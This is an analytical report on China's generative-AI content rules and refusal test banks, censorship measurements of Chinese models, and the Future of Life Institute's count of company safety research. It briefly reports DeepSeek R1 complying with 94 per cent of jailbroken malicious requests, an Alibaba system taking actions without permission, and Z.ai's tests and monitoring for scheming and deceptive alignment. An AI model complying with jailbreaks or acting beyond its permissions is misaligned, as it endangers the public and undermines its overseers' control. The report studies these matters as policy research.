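Regulators also act after launch. The law firm Merits & Tree reports in the July 2026 issue of its *人工智能月刊* that the first phase of a national campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over six million items of illegal information. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the stricter enforcement mainly to requirements for labelling AI-generated content and to new rules for particular sectors. A general AI law is still in preparation.

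### The 31 risks and the question banks

Both technical documents sort forbidden or faulty content into the same 31 risks, in five groups. They also set minimum numbers of test questions for each risk and of filter keywords for the first two groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Test questions per risk | Keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography | 50 | 200 |
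| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or occupation | 50 | 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringement of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 | None set |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy, harm to health | 20 | None set |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in, for example, medical services | 20 | None set |

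Politics is only part of this list. The standard also lists an unhelpful answer as a safety risk in some services, and elsewhere it requires providers to make answers more accurate and useful. Work to meet those requirements is both content compliance and product alignment. But the first two groups, politics and discrimination, account for 850 of the 1,130 questions that the per-risk minimums add up to.

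None of the 31 risks is specifically about weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. TC260-003 had a general sentence on such long-term dangers but included no test for them, and the national standard omits that sentence.

The company has to build three banks of questions and update them at least once a month. The first must contain at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out content that poses any of the 31 risks. Each risk has a minimum number of questions, and these minimums add up to 1,130, so the company decides how to distribute the other 870. An assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank and checks the model's answers by hand, then uses keywords and classifiers (models that sort text into categories) to check its answers to another sample of at least 1,000. The model passes if at least 90 per cent of its answers in each check contain none of the 31 risks.

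The second bank contains at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, which must cover the 17 risks in the first two groups. The third contains at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. The assessor draws at least 300 questions from each of these two banks. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions drawn from the second bank and no more than 5 per cent of those drawn from the third.

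Because of the third bank, a developer can't pass by making the model refuse every question about China. The model has to answer factual questions about the political system, and its answers have to be acceptable. Developers therefore have a reason to train the model on approved ways of discussing sensitive subjects, which researchers will miss if they count only refusals.

### Passing one test and failing the other

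With samples of 300 questions each, a model must refuse at least 285 of the questions it should refuse and no more than 15 of those it should answer. Suppose our company's first version refuses 288 questions in the first sample, or 96 per cent, and passes that test. It fails the second test by refusing 27 of the 300 permitted questions, or 9 per cent, because it has learned to react to words such as "Tibet" and "the Party" wherever they appear.

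The engineers then make the model less cautious. The new version passes on the permitted questions, refusing 12 of them (4 per cent), but it now fails on the forbidden ones because it refuses only 273 (91 per cent).

A simple model shows why adjusting the level of caution cannot solve this. Imagine that the chatbot gives each question a danger score and refuses when the score exceeds a threshold. Assume also that the scores in each bank follow a bell curve with the same spread. To refuse 95 per cent of the forbidden questions, the threshold must lie at least 1.645 standard deviations below their average score. To refuse no more than 5 per cent of the permitted ones, it must lie at least 1.645 above theirs. The averages therefore need to be this far apart:

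$$\frac{\mu_{\text{forbidden}} - \mu_{\text{permitted}}}{\sigma} \;\geq\; 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29$$

Here μ is the average score in each bank and σ is the standard deviation. In the example, both versions of the chatbot have a separation of about 3.1, so no threshold passes both tests. The engineers have to teach the model to tell the questions apart better, for instance with pairs of prompts that share a sensitive word but differ in intent.

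Chance also affects whether a model passes. A model whose true refusal rate is exactly 95 per cent would pass a random draw of 300 questions only slightly more than half the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, a model needs a true rate of nearly 97 per cent. But a company that assesses itself both writes the questions and grades the answers, so it can make the two banks of questions easier for its model to tell apart.

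### Where developers apply the rules

Compliance begins with the training data. Before collecting text from a source, the company checks a sample and rejects the source if more than 5 per cent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy". It checks again after collection and then filters everything it has kept. In the final assessment, at least 96 per cent of a random sample of 4,000 items must pass manual inspection, and at least 98 per cent of a larger sample must pass an automatic check. If the filtering is thorough, the model learns little about the removed material.

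Next, during fine-tuning, annotators write or label examples that teach the model how to handle the 31 risks, and at least one reviewer must approve each one. For ordinary training examples, the standard requires only spot checks of each batch.

Developers can also build the rules into the reward signals of reinforcement learning. The national standard lists reinforcement learning among the ways to correct problems that monitoring reveals after launch. DeepSeek's safety reward model supplied such a signal during R1's original training.

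The last layer of controls applies to the hosted service. Keyword lists and classifiers screen what users type, and human monitors follow complaints and changes in government policy. TC260-003 told providers to take measures such as suspending the service for anyone who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. The national standard lets each provider set and announce its own limit.

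DeepSeek described its version of this layer in the supplement to the Nature paper on R1. The service first checks a user's query against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 with instructions for judging the risk, and can then withdraw the answer. This explains why some early users of the app watched R1 write about a sensitive subject before the text disappeared.

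The 90 per cent test makes it difficult for a developer to rely on this outer layer instead of changing the model, even though the layer is easy to update. Both technical documents define model-generated content as the model's direct output before any other processing, so a filter that deletes bad answers cannot help a model pass if it writes too many of them. The refusal tests are less clear, because neither document states whether a refusal by an input filter counts as the model's own.

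The rule on raw output helps explain why political restrictions appear in models that anyone can download. The Interim Measures apply to services for the mainland public and contain no requirements for weights that a foreign user runs abroad. A company could train a compliant model for China and a different one for everyone else, much as Apple reportedly did, but it would then have to train and test two versions of every release.

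### Comparing downloaded weights with the hosted service

Open weights let researchers find out whether a refusal comes from the model itself or from the service built around it. They ask the same questions of a copy running on their own computers and of the developer's hosted service, repeating each question because answers vary. If the hosted service refuses 40 questions in 100 and the downloaded copy refuses 25 of them, something outside the downloaded weights probably accounts for the other 15. It could be a filter, a hidden instruction that the service adds to each prompt, or a difference between the two versions of the model. The downloaded copy's 25 refusals come from training.

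Naseh and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, assembled a large set of politically sensitive prompts that R1 refused but other models answered. They found the same behaviour in copies of R1 running outside DeepSeek's service and concluded that DeepSeek had probably introduced it during training. Because they selected prompts that R1 refused, their results show which subjects trigger a refusal and how wording affects it, but not how often R1 refuses political questions in general.

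When a researcher tests open weights through another company's servers, that company's own filters may also affect the results. Anzen Research, a little-known group that audited Moonshot's Kimi K3, warned that some of its figures for refusals and knowledge reflected the behaviour of the hosting provider as well as the model. The group has published its logs and settings, so others can check how much the provider affected them.

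The effects of data filtering and fine-tuning are harder to separate because both change the weights. One approach is to ask about the same event indirectly or in another language. If the model describes the event accurately in English but avoids it in Chinese, filtering did not remove the information. This test is only partial, because the Chinese internet is censored and a model may absorb an official account from ordinary Chinese text without any special training.

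Restrictions in the weights are not permanent either. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) noted in its assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. The comment concerned safeguards against misuse, but it applies equally to political refusals.

### Refusals in Chinese and American models

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused 36 per cent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models refused fewer than 3 per cent. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter and less accurate answers.

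Pan and Xu asked their questions in English as well as Chinese, and the gap between the two groups of models persisted. This weakens the suggestion that Chinese models merely repeat what is in Chinese-language text. As is common with peer-reviewed work on AI, several of the models were old by the time the study appeared.

The comparison with American models matters because models from outside China are also cautious about some governments. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, tested ten leading models, including some from outside China. According to HRIC (2026), a digital rights report by Human Rights in China, the models refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism involving countries that restrict speech, compared with 14 per cent for more permissive countries. Evidence for the effect of Chinese rules therefore has to show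 that Chinese models refuse to criticize the Chinese government more often than other models do on the same questions, not only that they refuse.

HRIC's own test of Kimi K3 lacks that comparison. K3 avoided questions about Xi Jinping, the Communist Party and the events of 4 June 1989, and suggested changing the subject, but it answered a question about Donald Trump directly and in detail. This fits what Pan and Xu found. But HRIC campaigns against Chinese censorship and described only a handful of questions. It also did not say whether it used Moonshot's service or the downloaded weights, so a filter could have produced the same replies.

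### Official narratives in the answers

CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, measures slant in models' answers. In its November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI asked political questions and compared the answers with a list of Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points. The "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of those talking points that a model's answers agree with.

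Kimi's score for agreement with talking points was about 26 per cent in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, and it showed very little agreement in Spanish or Arabic. Its Chinese score was about the same as that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI calls this a measure of censorship, but agreeing with talking points is different from refusing to answer. A model could score low because it answers candidly, or perhaps because it refuses to discuss the subject.

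The difference between languages has at least two possible causes. Moonshot may have concentrated its compliance training on Chinese prompts, or the model may have picked up the talking points from Chinese text. Later models could help show which, because the national standard calls for question banks in every language a service supports, a condition that TC260-003 did not spell out. The national standard took effect five days before Moonshot released this model. If companies follow it and compliance training is the main cause, the gap between Chinese and English should narrow.

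CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, published by its parent institute, NIST, found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as American reference models did. The ratio does not show how common such answers were, since rates of 4 per cent and 1 per cent would produce the same figure as rates of 40 and 10. CAISI enlarged its question set before testing Kimi, so the scores in the two reports are not comparable.

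CAISI has an interest in the result because it works for a government that treats Chinese AI as a strategic rival. It also decides which narratives count as the party's and which of those are misleading. Many of these judgments would be uncontroversial outside China, but they would be more convincing if they came from researchers with no stake in the rivalry.

*Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, claims that ideological alignment with the Communist Party is deepening with every new Chinese model. CAISI's data do not support that claim. In its comparison, Kimi K2 Thinking was about as aligned as the older R1-0528 in Chinese and less aligned in English. The models come from different companies, so this does not establish a downward trend, but it is hard to reconcile with a steady increase.

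Remler also describes China's AI rules as an instrument of political control rather than safety in the Western sense. The findings on slant, the first group of risks and the sensitive questions that the model must refuse all support the claim about political control. Remler goes too far in ruling out safety, because the same standard covers discrimination, privacy, protection of minors and bad medical advice, which Western regulators would also call safety issues.

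A model can pass the content tests and reliably refuse plainly worded questions about subversion, yet still help with a crime if the request is disguised. In the DeepSeek evaluation, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when CAISI applied a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. Both technical documents include instructions for providers to watch for attacks on a running service, but neither sets a pass mark for resistance to jailbreaks.

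## How much catastrophic-risk work the companies have published

China's content tests do not cover weapons of mass destruction or loss of control, so Chinese companies that publish research on those dangers do so largely by choice. The AI Safety Index, the broadest survey of what companies had published by mid-2026, covers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai but not Moonshot.

### How the index works

The Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Its staff gathered evidence from model reports, research papers, company policies, benchmark results and news coverage, and sent each company a survey in April 2026. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. Five are AI researchers: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sharon Li and Yi Zeng, who also heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The other two are Robert Trager,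 who studies international governance at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who runs the advocacy group Encode.

Anthropic came first with an average of 2.66 on a scale that runs to 4.3. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba (0.87) each received a D-, while DeepSeek failed with 0.47. The American company xAI (0.65) and the French company Mistral (0.33) failed too.

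These averages include matters that have little to do with catastrophe, such as user privacy and military contracts. The domain closest to catastrophic-risk research is Existential Safety. The reviewers criticized every company in that domain, and found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy". According to the Institute, those three scored above the rest only because they had stronger research records and gave more support to outside researchers. The gap in this domain therefore depends heavily on publications, which are easier to check than a reviewer's opinion of a strategy.

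### Counting the papers

The Institute counted each company's technical safety publications from 2023 to the end of May 2026.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
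| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI account for 114 of the 127 publications, or 90 per cent. The three Chinese companies account for 3 per cent, all from Alibaba. xAI and Mistral published none, so an empty record is not unique to Chinese companies.

The Institute counted publications that were plausibly useful for preventing large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. These included work on interpretability, oversight, dangerous-capability testing, and unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. They also included papers on "model organisms" of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to deceive or otherwise misbehave so that they can study the problem. The Institute excluded research aimed mainly at capabilities, papers on models making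 up answers, and model cards, the reports that developers release with new models.

These rules match catastrophic-risk research closely, except that they exclude model cards. If a developer measures how well its model could help with a biological attack and publishes the result in its model card, the count ignores that research. The omission probably lowers the leaders' counts most, because their model cards contain many such measurements. It also means that a zero for DeepSeek or Z.ai doesn't prove that the company's model reports contain nothing relevant.

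Alibaba's four publications are spread over three years, and the Institute's report gives their number but not their titles. Some work is hard to classify. In 2025, the Qwen team released Qwen3Guard, a family of models that sort prompts and answers into safe, controversial and unsafe. Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether this is a defence against large-scale misuse or content moderation. Adding or removing one such paper would change Alibaba's total by a quarter but would hardly affect the comparison with OpenAI.

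The count also gives a short evaluation the same weight as two years of interpretability work, and the Institute did not adjust for a company's size or the number of papers it publishes on other subjects. The ranking among the three leaders therefore means little, but these limitations are much less likely to explain the difference between 28 papers and none.

### Harmful answers and dangerous capabilities

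The model reports excluded from the count contain two kinds of test. In a harmful-answer test, the developer asks the model for something dangerous and records whether it refuses. In a dangerous-capability test, the developer tries to measure how much the model could do for someone who had got past its refusals. A model can do well on the first test and still be dangerous once someone removes its refusals.

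Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7 are an example of the second kind. Nine biology experts and two chemistry experts tested how well the model could help with known weapons. Anthropic also tested versions without the usual training to refuse, and gave some of them biological software and search tools. The experts found the model was good at pulling together published work but weak where a project needed a new approach.

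The Institute looked for tests like this in five areas: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming (hiding one's real aims from the people in charge) and manipulation. It found none for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max.

The Institute found one relevant figure for Z.ai's GLM-5, a score of 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Anthropic used the same benchmark as part of its cyber risk assessment for Opus 4.7. Z.ai reported its score as a measure of ability and did not discuss how an attacker might use that ability, so the Institute did not count the score as risk assessment. That seems right, although the score is still useful to outsiders who want to assess the risk themselves.

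The reviewers credited Alibaba with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency towards misalignment. They also mentioned an incident in which an Alibaba system took actions without permission, and judged that the company had handled it properly. Such an incident is directly relevant to loss of control, even if the developer never wrote a separate safety paper about it.

The leading companies also fall short of what the reviewers wanted. None of the nine companies had outsiders check the quality of its safety evaluations. None tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, which compares how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without the model's help. The Chinese companies reported almost no testing, while the leaders reported a large amount that they mostly designed, ran and interpreted themselves.

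### DeepSeek's evaluation of R1

DeepSeek's most detailed published safety evaluation is in the supplement to the 2025 Nature paper on R1. The researchers ran R1 and several rival models on six public benchmarks, which covered social bias, harmful requests and the refusal of harmless ones. They also wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English, covering 28 kinds of harm under headings such as discrimination, crime and unethical conduct. Finally, they tested R1 in 50 languages and with harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks.

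The researchers rated R1's safety without filters as moderate, roughly level with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They rated R1 much safer with the filters on DeepSeek's hosted service, which are not released with the weights.

This is a serious evaluation, and more than many developers of open models publish, but it is almost entirely about harmful answers. One of the public benchmarks, HarmBench, includes requests about chemical and biological weapons, so the work touches on catastrophic misuse. The score measures how often R1 complied with such requests, but not whether the instructions would have worked or would have helped someone who already had a search engine.

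The Nature paper on DeepSeek's R1 warns that a jailbroken version of the model can produce more workable plans for dangerous tasks, such as making explosives, because it reasons better than earlier models. Specialists could have tested this by comparing R1's plans with those of a weaker model or with what a novice could find online, but the paper reports no such comparison.

### Moonshot's record

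Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 has a short section on safety. The company used Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, to send K2 requests on subjects from insults to chemical and biological weapons. Some requests were plain, while others hid the subject in an encoding or built up to it over several turns. Moonshot compared K2's rate of safe responses with those of DeepSeek and Qwen models. Like most of DeepSeek's evaluation, this tests the model's answers rather than its capabilities.

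In October 2026, Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to hack. The test has weaknesses, but it is closer to Anthropic's practice than anything the Institute found at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. It came nearly five months after the Institute stopped collecting evidence.

Neither piece of work would have been included in the count of papers, because Moonshot published both as part of launching a model. Its record amounts to one conventional test for harmful answers and one small, recent test of a dangerous capability.

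### Z.ai's survey answers

Z.ai disclosed more in its response to the Future of Life Institute's survey than it had publicly. It described a Safety Center with at least ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, including jailbreak prevention and classifiers. The institute had asked companies to separate such work from forward-looking research, for example on interpretability or model organisms. Z.ai listed no forward-looking research, as one would expect from a company with no publications in the count.

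Some of Z.ai's other answers suggest that it does more than this. The company said it has a formal process for managing risks when its own staff use a model widely, though this is less strict than its process for public release. The internal process covers cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it). Z.ai said it keeps records of all internal use for at least 30 days and analyses them for abnormal activity, including unexpected attempts by a model to act in the real world. It also said it monitors outputs live and automatically edits or regenerates suspicious ones.

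In its survey response, Z.ai said that before release it had fine-tuned a model to excel at dangerous tasks, in order to see how dangerous it could become. It did this in one area, deceptive alignment and autonomy. OpenAI had not done this for GPT-5.5, and explained that the test mattered less for a model whose weights it does not release. Z.ai does release weights, so it has a better reason to run the test. But it appears to have published neither the method nor the result, both of which other developers of open models could have used.

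Z.ai said it had successfully tested its ability to return every user to an earlier model within 12 hours in an emergency, and had held at least one live emergency drill in the past year. These measures cover only Z.ai's hosted service, not downloaded copies of GLM-5.

Z.ai also said it has an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as people across most tasks) controllable and beneficial. It said it had not published the plan because the field is developing rapidly and many solutions remain uncertain. Uncertainty is a weak reason to withhold the plan, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published research agendas in the same conditions, and other researchers can criticize a tentative plan only if they can read it.

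The Institute did not check Z.ai's answers, and companies benefit from giving reassuring ones. Z.ai commissioned no outside testing before release that could have supported its claims. The questionnaire also named an older model, GLM-4.6, while the reviewers graded GLM-5, so it is unclear which model some of the answers describe. However, Z.ai admitted that it had no published safety framework and no outside tests, which makes it less likely that it simply chose the answers that looked best.

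If the answers are broadly accurate, at least one of the four companies does some work on loss of control that it has not published. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the survey. The Institute found no public plan from either company for monitoring its models during internal use, and the reviewers could not tell whether either had a private one.

### The Seoul commitments

Zhipu published less than it had promised. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and Zhipu was the only one of the four Chinese developers to sign. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The signatories also promised to set thresholds for intolerable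 risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

More than a year after the deadline, Z.ai told the Institute that it had not yet published a framework, and it did not publish one until November 2026. Mistral, another signatory, had not published one by June 2026 either.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did publish frameworks, but all four have since weakened or dropped promises to stop if a model became too dangerous. Google DeepMind's first version said it would pause development or deployment in certain circumstances. The second said only that it might do so, and later versions contain no such commitment. Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what competitors did, but has dropped that promise. Russell complained in the Institute's summary of the results that companies were now planning to release systems "even if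 it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

Zhipu failed for a long time to publish the framework it had promised, while the American companies published theirs and then withdrew the most demanding part. Even a weakened framework commits a company to particular tests, and outsiders can notice when it skips one or changes the wording. They could not hold Zhipu to account in this way while it had no framework.

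### The Chinese pledge of December 2024

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a set of AI safety commitments organized by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a state-backed industry body. Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, read the pledge as evidence that Chinese companies were converging with Western ones. The China Media Project, a research group that studies the language of Chinese media and politics, disputes that reading.

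The Seoul commitments and the Chinese pledge do closely resemble each other in their passages on transparency. The Seoul commitments call for companies to be open about how they carry out their promises and to share more sensitive details with trusted bodies such as governments. The Chinese pledge, as updated in July 2025, asks signatories to disclose their safety measures and to explain a model's abilities, limits and potential risks in its documentation. It also asks them to take part in international discussions of AI risk.

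But the same words can mean different commitments. The Chinese term *anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese officials also use it for political stability. A developer that tests its model for subversive content could sincerely say it had done *anquan* testing. A reader who knew only the English translation might assume it had tested whether the model would help someone make biological weapons. Some clauses are also narrower than they first appear. For example, the clause on responding to incidents concerns the security of a company's infrastructure, so it is more about hackers than about a model that escapes control.

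The signatories' later conduct is better evidence than the pledge's wording. If the pledge reflected a real convergence in practice, they should have begun to report tests for severe risks. Eighteen months later, the Institute found no safety framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu, and no dangerous-capability results except the CyberGym score, which fits the sceptical reading better. Singer's reading still has some merit as an account of what the companies were prepared to promise, and critics can cite a public promise. One reviewer of the index dismissed such commitments as "generic".

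### How far to trust the index

The Institute campaigns against the dangers it measures. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told the press that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". A panel less worried about existential risk would probably have given it less weight and might have left it out.

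This bias is more likely to lower every company's grades than to create the gap between Chinese and American companies. The reviewers failed xAI, gave Anthropic a D+ on Existential Safety and criticized Anthropic's military work. The count of papers also depends little on how worried the reviewers are, since even someone who dismisses the risk of loss of control can count the papers about it.

The Institute's count may also be incomplete because of how it was compiled. For most of the leading companies, the Institute updated a list by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that ran to July 2025. Its own staff added the entries for DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba, xAI and Mistral, and they may have missed papers in Chinese or work that employees published mainly under a university's name. Missing university work is a particular concern for Z.ai because of its roots at Tsinghua.

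Only a very large error would remove the gap, however. If the staff had missed two out of every three Alibaba papers, the true total would be 12, which is more than Meta's nine but less than half of OpenAI's 28. The staff found no papers from DeepSeek or Z.ai, and would have had to miss nine from each for those companies to match Meta.

The index is much weaker evidence of private effort. In its survey answers, for instance, Z.ai described monitoring and testing for which there was no public evidence. Researchers can rely fairly comfortably on the count to measure what Chinese companies contribute to shared safety knowledge, but to learn what the companies do internally they would need inspections, interviews or leaked documents, and the index has none of these for DeepSeek or Alibaba.

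Mistral made a different complaint, telling Axios that the index penalizes open models, whose customers can add safety controls that suit their own use. This is reasonable for ordinary products, since a bank and a games company may need different filters, but it is a poor answer to deliberate misuse, because a person who wants help with a weapon will not add the controls.

Open weights help safety research in a way that the count of papers does not measure. Outside researchers can examine the internal workings of a DeepSeek, Qwen or GLM model without asking permission, which they cannot do with Claude or GPT. The Institute recognized this in its evidence on support for outside research, and noted that DeepSeek also releases checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training. A university team could use these to study when a dangerous tendency first appears. Their paper would count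 as catastrophic-risk research and would have been much harder to write without DeepSeek, but it would not be counted in DeepSeek's total.

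## What each explanation predicts and what a comparison can show

The leading American developers publish far more catastrophic-risk research than the Chinese ones, but the two groups differ in so many ways that we can't infer the cause from the gap alone. Social scientists face the same problem when they compare a handful of countries, and they have worked out fairly precisely what such comparisons can and can't establish.

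### Mill's methods

The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic*, set out several ways of finding a cause by comparing cases. The strongest is the method of difference, which requires two cases that are alike in every respect except one condition. If the effect occurs only in the case where that condition is present, the condition is the cause or a necessary part of the cause. Laboratory scientists can often arrange such a comparison by adding one ingredient and changing nothing else.

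Mill thought nobody could do this with nations. His example was whether tariffs make a country rich. An investigator would need two countries with the same resources, people, habits and laws, except that only one protected its industries. But countries have reasons for their laws, so if only one has tariffs, the two probably also differ in their interests or opinions, and those differences could affect their wealth too. Kurzman (2025) points out in *The strange career of Millian methods in comparative social science* that many later researchers cited Mill as their authority for using the method on societies, although he had explicitly rejected that use.

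Chinese and American AI developers differ in at least five ways that could affect how much they study catastrophic risk: regulation, the founders' intellectual backgrounds, model capability, policy on releasing weights, and computing power. Computing power differs because American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. DeepSeek trained R1 on the H800, a chip whose performance Nvidia had restricted to comply with those controls.

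If each of the five differences is treated as a yes or no, there are 32 possible combinations, and the two groups are roughly at opposite extremes. Separating the effects of the differences would take at least six companies, one as a baseline and five that each differed from it in a single respect, but no such set exists. The differences also affect one another, as Mill would have expected. A shortage of chips makes it harder to reach the frontier, and a company with a weaker model may give away the weights to attract users.

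Commercial demand could explain why Chinese companies publish so little, but because demand is much the same for the American leaders, some second cause would have to explain why they publish more.

Mill's method of agreement looks for the one thing that otherwise different cases share. The Future of Life Institute found no technical safety papers from DeepSeek, Z.ai, xAI or Mistral. These companies come from three countries with different laws, and they all sell AI models, so the method might suggest that selling models is the cause of the lack of papers. But Mill objected that the same effect can have different causes. Content rules might have displaced the research at DeepSeek, while Mistral might have seen little need for it because its models were less capable. Knowing what the two companies have in common would then be little help in explaining why either published no technical safety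 papers.

Lieberson's *Small N's and big conclusions* lists four assumptions researchers must make to apply Mill's methods to a few cases. The cause must always produce the effect, measurements must be free of error, there must be only one cause, and causes must not interact. Comparisons of AI companies probably violate all four. For example, Alibaba published four papers under the same content rules as DeepSeek, so a strict application of the methods would rule out regulation as the cause of DeepSeek's silence. One misclassified paper could also reverse a result.

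In *Quality Meets Quantity*, Sekhon recommends a more realistic approach, which is to ask whether the effect is more probable when the suspected cause is present. Alibaba's papers would then count slightly against the regulatory explanation without disproving it. But estimating probabilities usually takes many cases, and there are only a few large AI developers.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

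The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Henry Teune argued in 1970 that comparative researchers should try to replace proper names with variables, an aim that the textbook chapter *Comparative Methods* also describes. Doing so here turns the description "Chinese developers publish little" into the claim "developers that have to pass content tests publish little," which researchers can check against companies elsewhere, or against the same companies after the tests change.

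Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* defines a theory's predictions, or observable implications, as what we should observe if the theory is true. The table shows what each of the four explanations predicts for five observations that could help tell them apart. Each cell refers to the amount of catastrophic-risk research unless otherwise noted.

| Observation | Commercial demand | Regulation | Culture and the spread of ideas | Distance from the frontier |
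|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western companies without safety-minded founders | Little | Depends on the laws they work under | Little | Depends on how capable their models are |
| Chinese institutes that sell no product | More than at companies | More than at companies, because they have no content tests to pass | Little, unless their staff have taken up the ideas | Little, unless they can study very capable models |
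| Chinese models sold abroad | More only if foreign buyers ask for it | More where foreign law requires it, and fewer political restrictions | No change | No change |
| One company as its models grow more capable | No change, unless the dangers cost it customers | No change, unless legal duties depend on capability | No change, unless its staff or their beliefs change | More |
| A change in the rules | The minimum needed to keep selling | A prompt shift towards whatever the new rules cover | Formal compliance and little more | Little beyond compliance while its models trail |

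No single observation isolates the commercial explanation. The cultural explanation makes the same prediction about Western companies, and the regulatory explanation makes the same prediction about Chinese institutes. Only the commercial explanation firmly predicts both little research at those Western companies and more at the institutes. Even this combination is imperfect evidence, because academics may have had more contact with Western safety researchers than company engineers have, which could also explain more research at the institutes. If the institutes turn out to publish a lot, it will matter where their staff first learned about the subject.

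Some compliance with a new law is consistent with every explanation, because even a company that cares only about sales will obey a law that could take its product off the market. The useful evidence is how soon the company acts and how far it goes beyond what the law requires. Its response to a recommended standard or a voluntary pledge may be more informative than its response to a binding law, because it can ignore the standard or pledge and keep selling.

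The most helpful comparisons follow one company over time. Its founders and home country stay the same, so these comparisons come closer to Mill's ideal than comparing DeepSeek with Anthropic does. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare use neighbourhoods in East and West Berlin as an example of a comparison with very strong controls. A comparison within one AI company is less well controlled, because while its models improve, the company also hires people, earns more and attracts attention from regulators. The slides also distinguish between a case and an observation. DeepSeek is one case, but its papers, job advertisements, model releases and filings provide many observations.

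Researchers can use such material for process tracing, which *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the researcher's questions and hypotheses. Much of this work involves establishing the order of events. Z.ai published its overdue safety framework in November 2026, the same month it announced its most capable model. The timing fits the frontier explanation, but Z.ai may also have been responding to pressure over its broken promise. Dated drafts, or an engineer's account of who asked for the framework and why, would help distinguish these explanations better than the announcement does.

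Collier, building on Van Evera's work, sorts evidence into four kinds of test. A hypothesis must pass one kind, the hoop test, to survive, but passing does not prove it. For instance, the frontier explanation implies that developers with weak models do little research on dangerous capabilities, and it would be in serious doubt if several had been publishing such research for years.

Passing a smoking-gun test can confirm a hypothesis, but failing one weakens it only slightly. The commercial explanation would gain strong support from minutes showing that DeepSeek's managers cancelled a study of loss of control because no customer would pay for it. Failing to find such minutes would hardly weaken the explanation, since companies seldom publish them. Collier calls weaker clues "straws in the wind". For example, an advertisement for staff to make a chatbot more reliable fits the commercial explanation,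 but almost any company might place one. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates its rivals, but such evidence is rare for questions like this one.

### A worked example

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, regard these categories as unnecessary, because evidence always favours one hypothesis over another to some degree. Their alternative is Bayes' rule, which for two explanations *H*₁ and *H*₂ and a piece of evidence *E* can be written as:

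$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

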